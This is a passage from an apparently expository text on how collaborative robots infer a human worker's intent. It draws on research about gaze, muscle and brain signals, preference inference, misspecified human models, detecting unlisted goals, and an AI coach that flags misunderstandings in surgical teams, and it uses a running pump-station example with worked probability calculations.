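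In the example that Saborío and colleagues describe in most detail, the worker was building type A, and a yellow part, a dark green part and a black part were missing. The robot brought the yellow part first because both types need it. It kept watching the worker add parts until it was confident about the type. Then it brought the dark green part, which only type A needs, and left the black part, which is for type B, in storage. This order followed from the costs and the robot's belief, and nobody had programmed it.

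The active step is clearest when every type-specific part is missing, because the worker then can't show which type they are building. The robot brought one of these parts and watched whether the worker used it. If not, it brought one for the other type. At the pump station, the arm could lift a seal into view and watch whether the worker reaches for it. This is slower than asking, but it works when the worker can't hear a question.

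Saborío and colleagues ran the system on a physical robot, but their measurements come from simulation. The simulated robot completed the type A example in all 20 runs. The runs took 344 seconds on average, and the worker spent 227 of those seconds, about two thirds, waiting for parts. Saborío and colleagues attribute the waiting to heavy computation and to the robot moving slowly for safety. They did not compare the system with a passive robot, so the experiment shows that active recognition can complete the task but not that it saves time. The robot also relied on the worker to make progress. When the worker was slow or idle, the robot just brought whatever was missing.

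### What gaze, movement, muscles, brain activity and speech reveal

The cameras in the insect-hotel system detected only parts, so the robot registered each action after the worker had finished it. Other sensors can pick up an action sooner. When someone lifts a cup, their eyes settle on the rim before their hand moves, and their forearm muscles tense for the expected weight before the cup leaves the table. Brain activity starts building hundreds of milliseconds before the movement. Wu and colleagues recorded all three signals because gaze reflects the next object, muscle activity reflects the expected effort, and brain activity reflects the preparation of the movement. They treat each as an incomplete and noisy measurement of intent.

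In *Early Detection of Human Handover Intentions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) compared gaze, hand motion and brain signals in a single experiment. Fifteen people sat opposite a robot and moved a sponge across a table. On some trials they handed it to the robot, and on others they put it down, either at its final position or at a halfway point where the robot would pick it up. Every trial began with picking up the sponge, so that the first movement would not reveal which action would follow. A screen showed participants which action to perform and, 5 seconds later, signalled "Go!"

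The researchers trained programs to separate handovers from the other actions and scored them by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen handover above a randomly chosen other action. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the time after the signal at which the median score reached each level and stayed there. It uses the method that scored better for each type of data, which was a neural network for gaze and hand motion and a simpler linear method for brain signals.

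| AUC reached | Gaze | Hand motion | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| 0.70 | 1.25 s | 2.25 s | 3.75 s |
| 0.80 | 1.75 s | 2.75 s | never |
| 0.90 | 2.75 s | never | never |

Gaze was about a second ahead of hand motion. Participants sometimes took up to a second to start moving after the signal, so the times overstate the delay from the start of the movement. The design also put hand motion at a disadvantage, because the hands did the same thing at first in every condition and the hand tracker took only 5 readings a second, compared with 25 for gaze. Hand motion would probably do better in ordinary assembly, where a reach for a cover may look different from a reach for a seal from the start. Hand tracking also doesn't require the worker to wear anything.

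How far ahead people look depends on the task. They typically look at an object about 600 milliseconds before they grasp it, according to a figure that Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, take from Land and Hayhoe. People can also look ahead of a moving object. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, trained a robot to catch a rolling ball with a crosshair drawn on its camera image. The robot caught the ball in 52% of attempts when the crosshair marked the point where a person would be expected to look, compared with 12% when it marked the ball's current position.

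People also look at objects they don't want. Shahid and colleagues built a robot that fetches the part a worker looks at, and it filters out passing glances by averaging the worker's gaze over the last 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. This delay uses up the whole 600-millisecond lead, though it matters less for parts the worker can't reach anyway. Thirty people did assembly tasks with both the gaze system and a touchscreen. They found gaze less physically demanding, and it rarely selected the wrong part, but they weren't significantly faster with it, and 14 preferred the touchscreen. The participants knew that a steady look would bring the part, so their gaze was more like an instruction than a sign of intent that the robot had to interpret.

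Electrodes on the skin can pick up muscle activity before the limb visibly moves. *Signals vs. Videos* (2025) reports that one such system detected the start of a squat 0.3 seconds ahead with 84% accuracy. The main difficulty is that the signals vary with the person, fatigue and electrode placement. In *Why Personalization Matters*, Carminati, Braglia and colleagues (2026) used an armband that records both muscle activity and arm motion to recognise 53 kinds of movement, from hand signs to giving a tool to a robot. The F1 score, which penalises both missed movements and false detections, was 81% when the program had trained on other recordings from the same people and 20% when it was tested on someone new.

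Training the program on seven examples of each movement from the new person raised its recognition of that person's movements to more than 65%. At the pace of the original sessions, recording these examples would take about 40 minutes per worker, which a factory might accept for permanent staff but is unlikely to accept for temporary ones. A smaller vocabulary would make some movements easier to recognise. With only six categories, the program recognised 86% of "give" movements by people who were not in its training data, but only 34% of their "stop" movements. That is a serious weakness, since "stop" is probably the signal that a worker most needs a robot to recognise.

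Brain signals begin earliest but have so far been the least useful. When Khanna and colleagues averaged many trials, they could see the brain preparing to move almost 2 seconds before the cue to go. But a robot has to interpret one trial at a time, and on single trials the brain signals did not reliably separate handovers from other actions before the movement began. A program that combined them with gaze and hand motion did slightly better than chance about a second before the cue. Movement also disturbs the electrodes, so Wu and colleagues made their most detailed brain recordings at a fixed desk with people keeping as still as possible, which someone assembling pumps can't do.

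With speech, a worker can state a subgoal or a preference outright. "This seal's cracked, and I always check the groove before I put in a new one" gives the robot information about both, which it could otherwise get only by watching the worker with several pumps. But the worker may not think to say this until the robot's arm is already moving toward the cover. Factory noise also makes speech harder to recognise, as Carminati et al. and Shahid et al. point out.

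## Why human intent is hard to infer

When the worker says nothing, the robot has to infer intent from behaviour alone. The argument that this is hard has three premises:

1. What people do depends on their goals, their beliefs and their skill together. Skill includes planning as well as dexterity.
2. The robot observes only what people do.
3. Different combinations of goal, belief and skill can produce the same behaviour.

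If all three hold, behaviour alone does not determine the goal. At the pump station, at least three combinations would bring the worker's hand back to a seal that is already in place:

| The worker wants next | The worker believes | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| A new seal | The seal is cracked | Seats seals well |
| The cover | The seal is twisted | Seats seals well |
| The cover | The seal is fine | Clumsy, and knocks the seal by accident |

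More observation can help here, since seeing fingers under the edge of the seal would be evidence against the explanation that the worker is clumsy. But in a stronger version of the argument, no amount of observation is enough.

### Why more data and simpler explanations do not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into a policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. All the person's biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

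Even if the robot knew the person's whole policy π and could predict everything the person would ever do, it could not rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, there is a possible planner (a mapping from rewards to behavior) that ignores R and outputs π. A robot that picks the wrong R can do great harm by the person's own standards. Whatever the robot does, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible robot would.

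One might hope to escape by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of three absurd pairs. In terms of the pump station:

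- The worker values nothing and would make these movements whatever they valued.
- The worker values exactly the movements they make, for their own sake, and has no interest in pumps.
- The worker hates making exactly these movements, and always picks the action they hate most.

These explanations are about as simple as any that fit. A sensible account of the worker is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but state it only as a conjecture. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

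Another result does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A competent worker who wants sound pumps therefore behaves exactly like one who wants leaky pumps but always chooses the worst way to get them, and the robot cannot use simplicity to decide between the two explanations.

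### What ordinary assumptions remove

Nobody watching the worker would seriously consider the leaky-pump theory. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and argue that people can judge each other's goals because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that a machine with a few of them could learn the rest from data.

The inverse planning described in the previous section already contains such assumptions. Its choice rule makes better actions more likely than worse ones, which rules out a worker who always picks the action they hate most. Its list of goals includes "new seal" and "cover" but not "make this exact movement", so it excludes workers who value movements for their own sake. A narrow task also helps, because the robot needs to know only enough of the worker's reward function to choose a part.

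The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to a robot at a workbench than to a machine that tries to learn everything people value. It still shows that the robot's conclusions depend partly on the assumptions, so wrong assumptions can lead to wrong conclusions however much data the robot has.

A robot that asks a question still has to make assumptions, because the answer is also behaviour it must interpret. A worker who says "new seal" could in principle mean anything. The robot has to assume that people usually understand the question and mean what they say, but this is much safer than most of the assumptions it needs to interpret a worker's reach.

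### When the person has a false belief

Suppose someone swaps the trays of seals and covers during a break. A worker who wants a seal reaches for the left-hand tray, where the seals used to be. A robot that assumes the worker knows the layout will infer that they want a cover.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for explaining odd actions by a wrong idea of how the world works:

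1. The program observes people doing tasks whose goals it knows.
2. It looks for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make what people did close to optimal.
3. In a new task with an unknown goal, it uses those beliefs to estimate what result the person expects from each action. It then carries out whichever action will really produce that result.

They tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine landing sites served as the tasks with known goals. People played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. When it translated their actions accordingly, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions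 were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

This is good evidence that a false belief can explain what looks like random error, but weaker evidence that the program had identified the belief correctly. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft is probably easier for anyone to land. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, so a general slowdown might have achieved some of the same benefit.

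The need for known goals is a more serious limitation. If the program learns from a single task, it can explain any action by supposing that the player expects every action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues found that learning beliefs without knowing the goals was usually too difficult in practice. This is a small-scale version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, but the worker's belief about the trays will last only until they look down.

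In the case of the swapped trays, the robot can resolve the mismatch by asking what the worker wants, because the worker knows they want a seal even though they are wrong about where the seals are. Asking where the seals are would not help much, because the worker would give the old location. Sometimes a false belief produces the intent, as when a worker mistakes a harmless scratch for a crack and sincerely asks for a new seal that the pump doesn't need.

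### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

Even if the worker's beliefs are correct, the robot's model of how people behave will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a small error in that model affects the inferred reward. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the person more often does things the model gives a low probability. For example, if the model gives an 80% chance of reaching back and a 20% chance of holding out a hand, but the true chances are 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.10.

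Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a push does, the model can be arbitrarily close to the truth in every situation and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the robot happened to observe. In their worked example, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action from one narrow band, but only for certain values of the reward.

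Real people are unlikely to deviate in such an inconvenient way. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c is a positive constant that measures how sharply a person's choices distinguish one reward from another. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising the value of something makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. When this condition holds, halving the divergence halves the maximum expected error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

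When Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning, small errors in the assumed model of the person produced small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell as they moved the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards this imitation.

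The encouraging result seems more relevant to a cobot than the discouraging one, but it comes from easy cases. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The analysis also assumes that a correct model of the person would identify the true reward, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example that violates the condition, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

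The kind of error also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that using the standard noisily rational model for people who are irrational in some other way damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. Under the standard model, this is evidence that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much. Similarly, a robot might conclude that a worker dislikes the parts in the far tray when the worker has never looked in it.

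A worker can say which part they want, but can't tell the robot how noisily they move or how far ahead they plan. A question therefore settles the current choice without correcting the model. Answers can still help correct it over time, because each one tells the robot what the worker wanted during the movement just before the question. A few dozen answers would give the robot examples with known goals, which Reddy and colleagues' method needs.

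### When the goal is not on the robot's list

A robot's hypothesis space is the set of intents it can consider. If the worker wants to clean the groove under the seal but the robot's hypothesis space contains only "cover" and "new seal", Bayes' rule will split all the probability between those two wrong intents.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for detecting this using β, the rationality parameter from the previous section. Most systems fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the objective. The estimate is high when some known objective explains the person's input well, and low when the input looks inefficient under every known objective. A low estimate suggests that the person cares about something the robot doesn't know about.

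When someone pushes the arm to correct it, the robot estimates β from the effort that seems wasted:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's actual push and u\* is the smallest push that would have made the same change to the things the robot keeps track of, such as the cup's height above the table. The number k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the person's push has a squared size of 4. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 3.5, the wasted effort is only 0.5. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 0.5, the wasted effort is 3.5, which is seven times as large, and β is one seventh as high. In this second case, the person was probably trying to do something else, such as turn the cup upright, and lowered it by accident, so the robot changes its objective only slightly, or not at all.

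Bobu and colleagues first tested the general idea on demonstrations in which twelve people moved a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, an objective in the robot's model, the robot had high confidence in the right objective for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not an objective in the model, the robot had low confidence in every objective it considered.

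The method failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. The method can also make the opposite mistake, where single demonstrations look noisy even though the right objective is among the robot's candidate objectives. This happened when people who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's objective favoured lowering it at once.

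In a separate study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list lacked the feature they were correcting, and there the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when it estimated β than when it used a fixed value. In the other tasks, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants' survey answers differed significantly between the methods on unintended learning, but not on whether the robot had understood how they wanted the task done. This makes sense, because estimating β keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it what the person wanted.

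Low confidence is a good reason to ask, but the wording of the question matters. A worker who wants to clean the groove can say so if asked "What do you need?", but not if asked to choose between "Cover or new seal?" The open question helps only if the robot can represent "clean the groove" once it hears it. The robot also won't ask when a wrong objective happens to fit, as with the laptop. Adding an explicit "other" option to the list, covered in the next section, has the same weakness.

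### Intent that changes or has not formed

The methods so far mostly assume that the person wants one thing throughout. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mason whose crew moves indoors when it starts to rain. The robot has been bringing sand and water for bricklaying. The site is too loud for the mason to announce the change, so the robot has to infer it when the mason reaches for drywall screws.

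One robot cooks with a person, who can choose among up to 30 recipes. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might still be relevant. When no subset combined with the latest action fits any recipe, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes. It looks for earlier actions that could belong to the new recipe, starting with the most widely useful ones. For example, chopped vegetables remain relevant when someone switches from a salad to a stew. The robot then does the steps that many recipes share, leaving the person to do the distinctive steps that reveal the new goal.

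Ghose and colleagues report that this method identified the new goal faster than three others, two of which assumed that goals never change. But the method assumes that the robot sees every action perfectly, that the person and robot take turns, and that nobody can repeat an action. The last assumption would exclude the pump worker, who has to seat a second seal after removing the first. Both the old and new goals must also be on the robot's list. If the person switches to an unlisted recipe, the robot will still detect that their actions don't fit the old one, but it will look for an explanation only among the listed recipes.

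Changed intent is the easiest of these difficulties to resolve by asking. A question like "Do you still want the cover?" takes a second or two, and the worker knows the answer. But the robot needs a reason to ask, and it has none while the worker's actions fit both the old goal and the new one. The answer is also valid only until the worker changes their mind again.

A robot cannot infer an intent that the worker has not yet formed. Suppose the worker has noticed a mark on the seal and is still deciding whether it is a crack. The worker doesn't yet want either part. Asking "cover or new seal?" at this moment may get an accurate "hang on", or it may push the worker into a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research from 1983 in which even the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A robot that always names the cover first could influence the intent it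 is trying to infer.

People may also know roughly what they want without being able to put it into words, which Ghose and colleagues consider likely in complex tasks. In these cases the robot does better to wait, or to do something useful under either intent, such as clearing away the old packaging. (Some patients can't express an intent at all, which is a separate problem for robots in care.)

### Several people with different intents

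Now suppose two people work at the pump station. One reaches back towards the seal because she wants a new one, and the other holds out a hand because he wants a cover. A robot that treats both movements as evidence about a single intent, with the same starting belief and probabilities as in the previous section, will calculate:

- New seal: 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016
- Cover: 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081

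The robot will be 84% confident in "cover", although one of the two people wants a seal. Keeping a separate belief for each person removes this error, but the robot then has to decide whom to serve first. If both people are working on the same pump, it may also have to decide whose preference to follow. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

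Asking both people will reveal the conflict but won't resolve it unless they agree. If they don't, someone with authority has to set a rule, for example that a request to stop or inspect takes priority over a request to continue. Better inference can't replace such a rule, because the robot may already know exactly what each person wants.

### Habits, and people who adapt to the robot

A robot can mistake a worker's habit for a sign of intent. Suppose a worker touches every seal after seating it, whether they want the cover or a new seal next. The touch is equally likely either way, so the robot's belief in "new seal" should stay at 10%. A robot that uses the average worker's probabilities will raise it to 47% on every pump. Asking "cover or new seal?" gives the right answer each time, but a robot that doesn't learn from the answers will have to keep asking on every pump. Asking why the worker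 touched the seal may not help, because people often don't notice their own habits. Watching the same worker for a few dozen pumps is probably better.

People also change their behaviour once they learn how the robot reacts. If touching a seal brings an unwanted replacement, a worker will learn not to touch it unless they want a new one. Suppose the chance that someone who wants the cover touches the seal falls from 10% to 1%. A touch should now raise the belief in "new seal" to 90%, but a robot that still uses the old probabilities will raise it only to 47%, even though the worker's behaviour has become easier to read. Adaptation can also make intent harder to infer. If touching a seal brings an annoying question, the worker may stop touching seals even when they want to check one, and the robot will lose a useful sign.

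A person who anticipates the robot's response is in effect playing a game with it, and the robot would need game theory to interpret each action. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this out, and assume that people who demonstrate or correct a movement don't anticipate the response in this way. That seems reasonable for a single push on the robot's arm, but less so for someone who has worked beside the same robot for a month. People can even adapt from the start if they know how the robot will react, as the users of Shahid and colleagues' gaze-controlled robot did.

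By asking a question, the robot can find out what the worker wants now, but not how their behaviour will have changed by next week. So it has to keep updating its model of each worker and give recent observations more weight than old ones.

### Which difficulties remain for multimodal models

Multimodal models, which are large AI models that process images or video as well as text, might seem to avoid many of these problems. They have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including what people say about each other's motives, so they may have absorbed many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say inference requires.

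*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran et al., 2025) tested such models on video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The models had to choose the wearer's goal, current belief, and next action.

| Question | Guessing | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33% | over 80% | close to 90% |
| Belief | 25% | about 50% | 70% |
| Next actions | 25% | about 50% | 77% |

The models did well at identifying the person's overall goal, which is obvious at a pump station anyway. They did much worse at identifying what the person believes and will do next, which a robot needs to know to bring the right part. The gap is partly due to the test's design, since the wrong answers about beliefs and actions were all compatible with the true goal. The human scores come from only four people. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models tested, wrote the "correct" answers from descriptions of the video,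 and nobody asked the camera wearers what they had believed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

Goals outside the hypothesis space also remain a problem. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which the best model picked the wearer's goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to propose goals themselves, they produced relevant ones only 55% of the time. A robot at work is not given a list that is sure to contain the right goal, as the models were in the multiple-choice test.

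*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports that an earlier model, GPT-4V, was good at recognising true beliefs in a 2024 test but failed systematically on false beliefs and on goals. *Visual Intention Grounding for Egocentric Assistants* (2025) found that, when given verbal requests, models tended to mistake an object that someone mentioned for the one they wanted. For example, if a worker says "this cover won't sit flat on that seal", a robot might wrongly bring another cover.

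*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, points to a more basic problem. In one test, the model LaViLa had to pick the right caption for a clip from options that differed by a single word. It scored 74% when the word was a noun and 47% when it was a verb. LaViLa is also an older model, but this weakness is a problem for a robot co-worker because "seats the seal" and "removes the seal" differ only in the verb.

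In all these video tests, the person can't react to the model, so the tests can't measure how well a model copes with people who adapt to it. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing shared work, with 13 tasks in which a person instructs the robot, works with it or interferes with it. It reports that current robot-control models handle objects well but struggle with timing and with acting on the person's intent.

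## Detecting that the task model and the person's behaviour disagree

A robot that can't work out what a worker wants may still be able to notice that its explanation of the worker's behaviour is wrong. This is easier because the robot only has to reject one explanation, not find the right one. The usual evidence is behaviour that is inconsistent with the task model, but such inconsistency doesn't always occur together with a misalignment between the model and the worker's intent.

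### Misalignment and inconsistency

All four combinations can occur at the pump station, where the robot expects the worker to want the cover next:

| | The behaviour fits the task model | The behaviour is improbable under the task model |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The worker wants the cover and holds out a hand for it. | The worker wants the cover but knocks the seal out with a sleeve. |
| Misaligned | The worker wants a new seal and starts by turning the housing round, as they would before fitting a cover. | The worker wants a new seal and prises the old one out. |

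A robot that looks only for inconsistencies will raise a false alarm when the worker accidentally knocks the seal out or when there is a sensor fault. For example, if a glove hides the seal, the robot may detect an empty housing while the worker waits for the cover. These false alarms often clear up within seconds, because the worker pushes the seal back in or moves the glove. A second camera helps with sensor faults but not with slips, since the seal did come out.

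The same robot will miss the misalignment when the worker turns the housing round. If people do this equally often before replacing a seal and before fitting a cover, the probability the robot assigns to the cover stays at 90%, and better sensors would not change that. The robot can detect the misalignment only once the two plans stop sharing steps, and by then the arm may already be bringing the cover. Waiting reduces both kinds of error but leaves less time for a useful warning.

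### Why uncertainty is a poor alarm

A robot can become more certain when none of its explanations fit the person's behaviour, so a robot that raises an alarm only when it is uncertain can miss a mismatch.

Suppose the worker lifts the whole housing off the bench and turns to the shelf behind, to set this pump aside for an inspector. The robot's hypothesis space contains only "cover" and "new seal". Its designers estimated that a worker who wants the cover makes this movement with a probability of 0.02, and one who wants a new seal with a probability of 0.01. The robot starts from its usual 90% and 10%:

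- Cover: 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018
- New seal: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The two products add up to 0.019, so the robot's confidence in "cover" rises from 90% to 95%. Confidence rises because Bayes' rule only compares the listed intents with each other, and "cover", though a bad explanation, is twice as good as "new seal". The entropy of the robot's belief falls from 0.47 bits to 0.30, so an alarm based on uncertainty is now less likely to go off than before the worker moved.

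The robot needs the sum, which is the probability it assigned to this movement in advance. Here, it expected such a movement about once in 53 pumps. Bayes' rule uses the sum only to rescale the products, but the robot could keep it and raise an alarm whenever it is low.

However, low probability alone doesn't mean that anything is wrong. If the camera records the position of the worker's hand to the nearest centimetre, every position has a low probability, including those on an ordinary pump. The robot must also check whether a different explanation would have predicted the movement better.

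### Adding an "other" hypothesis

Designers can provide this comparison by adding "other" to the list, to stand for every intent they didn't think of. Suppose "other" starts at 2% and gives the movement a probability of 0.2, while "cover" and "new seal" share the remaining 98% in the same proportions as before:

- Cover: 0.882 × 0.02 = 0.0176
- New seal: 0.098 × 0.01 = 0.0010
- Other: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0040

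The probability of "other" rises to 18%. The chance that "cover" is wrong is now 22%, compared with 5% when the list had only two entries. Whether 22% is high enough to justify a question depends on how much trouble a question and a wrong part would each cause, which the next section discusses.

The extra entry, "other", does little harm on ordinary pumps. When the worker holds out a hand for the cover, that action has a probability of 0.9 under "cover" and 0.2 under each of the remaining two entries, so the probability of "other" falls from 2% to about 0.5%.

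The designers have to choose two numbers. They can estimate the starting belief by watching the work and counting how often someone wants something that isn't on the list. Ten times in 500 pumps would give 2%. The probability of each movement under "other" is harder to choose, because nobody knows in advance how a worker with an unlisted intent will behave. One neutral choice is to divide the probability equally among the kinds of movement that the camera can distinguish. With five kinds, each gets 0.2, as in the example. With 20 kinds, each gets 0.05, and the same movement raises much less suspicion:

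| Starting belief in "other" | Belief after the movement, at 0.2 | Belief after the movement, at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 12% |

The result ranges from 3% to 36% although the worker's behaviour is the same, so it is safer to treat these values as settings than as facts about workers. Designers can try several values on recordings of real work and keep those that catch most of the recorded surprises without flagging too many ordinary pumps. The settings will need checking again if the job or the camera changes.

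The probability of "other" also rises very little when a wrong intent on the list happens to fit the worker's action. Suppose the worker reaches for an undamaged seal to clean the groove under it. A reach has a probability of 0.1 under "cover", 0.8 under "new seal" and 0.2 under "other". The reach mostly raises the probability of "new seal", and "other" stays at about 2%.

### Comparing what each team member believes

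A robot can also look for misalignment by estimating what each member of a team takes the plan to be, and checking whether the estimates match. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, designed a program to do this for surgical teams. Their AI Coach observes the state of the task and everyone's actions, but it can't observe how each person understands the plan. For each member i, it calculates the probability of each possible understanding x:

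P(xᵢ | observations) ∝ P(xᵢ) × Πⱼ πᵢ(aᵢⱼ | sⱼ, xᵢ)

P(xᵢ) is the starting probability that member i has understanding x. The policy πᵢ gives the probability that this member takes action a in state s if they have that understanding. The coach applies Bayes' rule to each person separately, multiplying the starting probability by the action probabilities from every step j so far. It picks the most probable understanding for each person and reports misalignment if these understandings differ. The task is simpler for a robot working with one person, because the robot already knows its own task model.

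The first test case comes from heart surgery. After a patient comes off the heart-lung machine, the surgeon asks a resident anaesthetist to give protamine, which reverses heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. The resident should give protamine in small amounts over 5 to 10 minutes, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. But teams always give heparin in one dose, so an inexperienced resident may assume that protamine is given the same way. Seo and colleagues cite a real operation in which a resident made this mistake despite supervision by a senior anaesthetist. A sterile drape separates the surgeon from the resident, so the surgeon may not see the mistake.

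In the simulation, the surgeon always expected the gradual method of giving protamine, and the resident had a 50% chance of planning to give it all at once. A single dose caused a bad reaction 80% of the time, compared with 1% for the gradual method. The coach could measure how much protamine the patient had received, so it always identified the misunderstanding afterwards. This has some value because it picked up 31 near misses, in which the resident made the mistake but the patient did not react.

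To prevent harm, the coach has to detect the misunderstanding before the resident gives the drug. The only clue at that point is how much the resident has communicated. Seo and colleagues assumed that residents who understand the procedure talk to the surgeon more, for example to give updates or ask for supervision.

An invented example shows how weak this clue can be. Suppose residents who understand the procedure speak up in 60% of steps, and those who don't speak up in 30%. If the coach initially considers both possibilities equally likely and observes three steps, it will suspect a misunderstanding in anyone who speaks up in at most one of them. It will then correctly suspect 78% of the residents who don't understand, but also wrongly suspect 35% of those who do.

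The simulation produced similar results. The resident had the wrong understanding in 155 of the 300 runs, and the coach had identified 119 of these (76.8%) when the surgeon made the request. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 51.7% for a coach that always reported misalignment.

In a second simulation, a scrub nurse asks a circulating nurse to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the circulating nurse may misunderstand which. The coach can detect the request but not which item was requested, so it infers both nurses' understanding from the state of the surgery and where the circulating nurse goes. Seven steps into the simulation, five of them after the request, it detected 75.9% of misunderstandings. With the full record of about 30 steps it detected 98.5%, but by then the circulating nurse has usually delivered the wrong tool.

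These are best-case results, because the coach knew the exact policies that generated the simulated behaviour and saw every action. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions may be hard to meet in practice, and were working on ways to learn the policies from data. The coach also considers only two ways of understanding each task, and a resident who has picked up the wrong syringe fits neither.

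### False alarms when misalignment is rare

Seo and colleagues don't give the number of false alarms in the protamine case, but we can estimate it from the coach's accuracy. The coach was right in 66.3% of the 300 runs, or about 199. Of these, 119 were misaligned, so about 80 were aligned. There were 145 aligned runs in total, so the other 65 or so were false alarms, a rate of about 45%.

In the simulation, about 65% of the alarms were still true, because more than half the residents had misunderstood. In a real hospital the proportion would presumably be far smaller. Suppose it is 1 in 100, and the coach detects misunderstandings and raises false alarms at the same rates as before. In 10,000 operations:

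- 100 residents have misunderstood, and the coach catches 77 of them.
- 9,900 residents have understood, and the coach raises about 4,440 false alarms.

Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true. This figure is also calculated, using an assumed rate of 1 in 100, and is not a finding from the study. Misalignment at the pump station is more common because about one seal in ten is bad, but even there only 16% of such alarms would be true.

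Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less in life-critical tasks, where the aim is to prevent harm. That is reasonable for a single operation, since checking takes a few seconds and the reaction can kill the patient. It is less convincing over a year of operations, because a team that hears almost sixty alarms for every real problem will probably stop taking them seriously, even the true ones.

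Because misunderstandings are rare, one could lower the coach's starting probability of a misunderstanding to 1%. The coach would then raise far fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. The underlying problem is that an alarm is only 1.7 times as likely when the resident has misunderstood as when they haven't. For half the alarms to be true without catching fewer real cases, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 45% to below 0.8%.

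With evidence this weak, the team might do better without a detector. The surgeon could ask every resident, "You're giving this gradually?" That would take a little over twice as many questions as the coach's alarms would prompt, but it would catch nearly everyone who had misunderstood. A detector is more useful when its evidence is strong or when there are too many possible misunderstandings to ask about each one.

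### Four kinds of discrepancy in what people say

The AI Coach looks for disagreement about one fact at a time, but two people's mental models can differ in several ways. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, distinguish four types of discrepancy that can show up when teammates talk. The pump-station examples are invented:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | One member believes something and another believes the opposite. | The worker thinks the seal is cracked, and the robot has it recorded as sound. |
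| Omission | One member's model lacks something that another member believes. | The worker knows that one tray holds a bad batch, and the robot has no record of it. |
| False belief | A member believes something that is known to be untrue. | The worker thinks there are spare seals in an empty drawer. |
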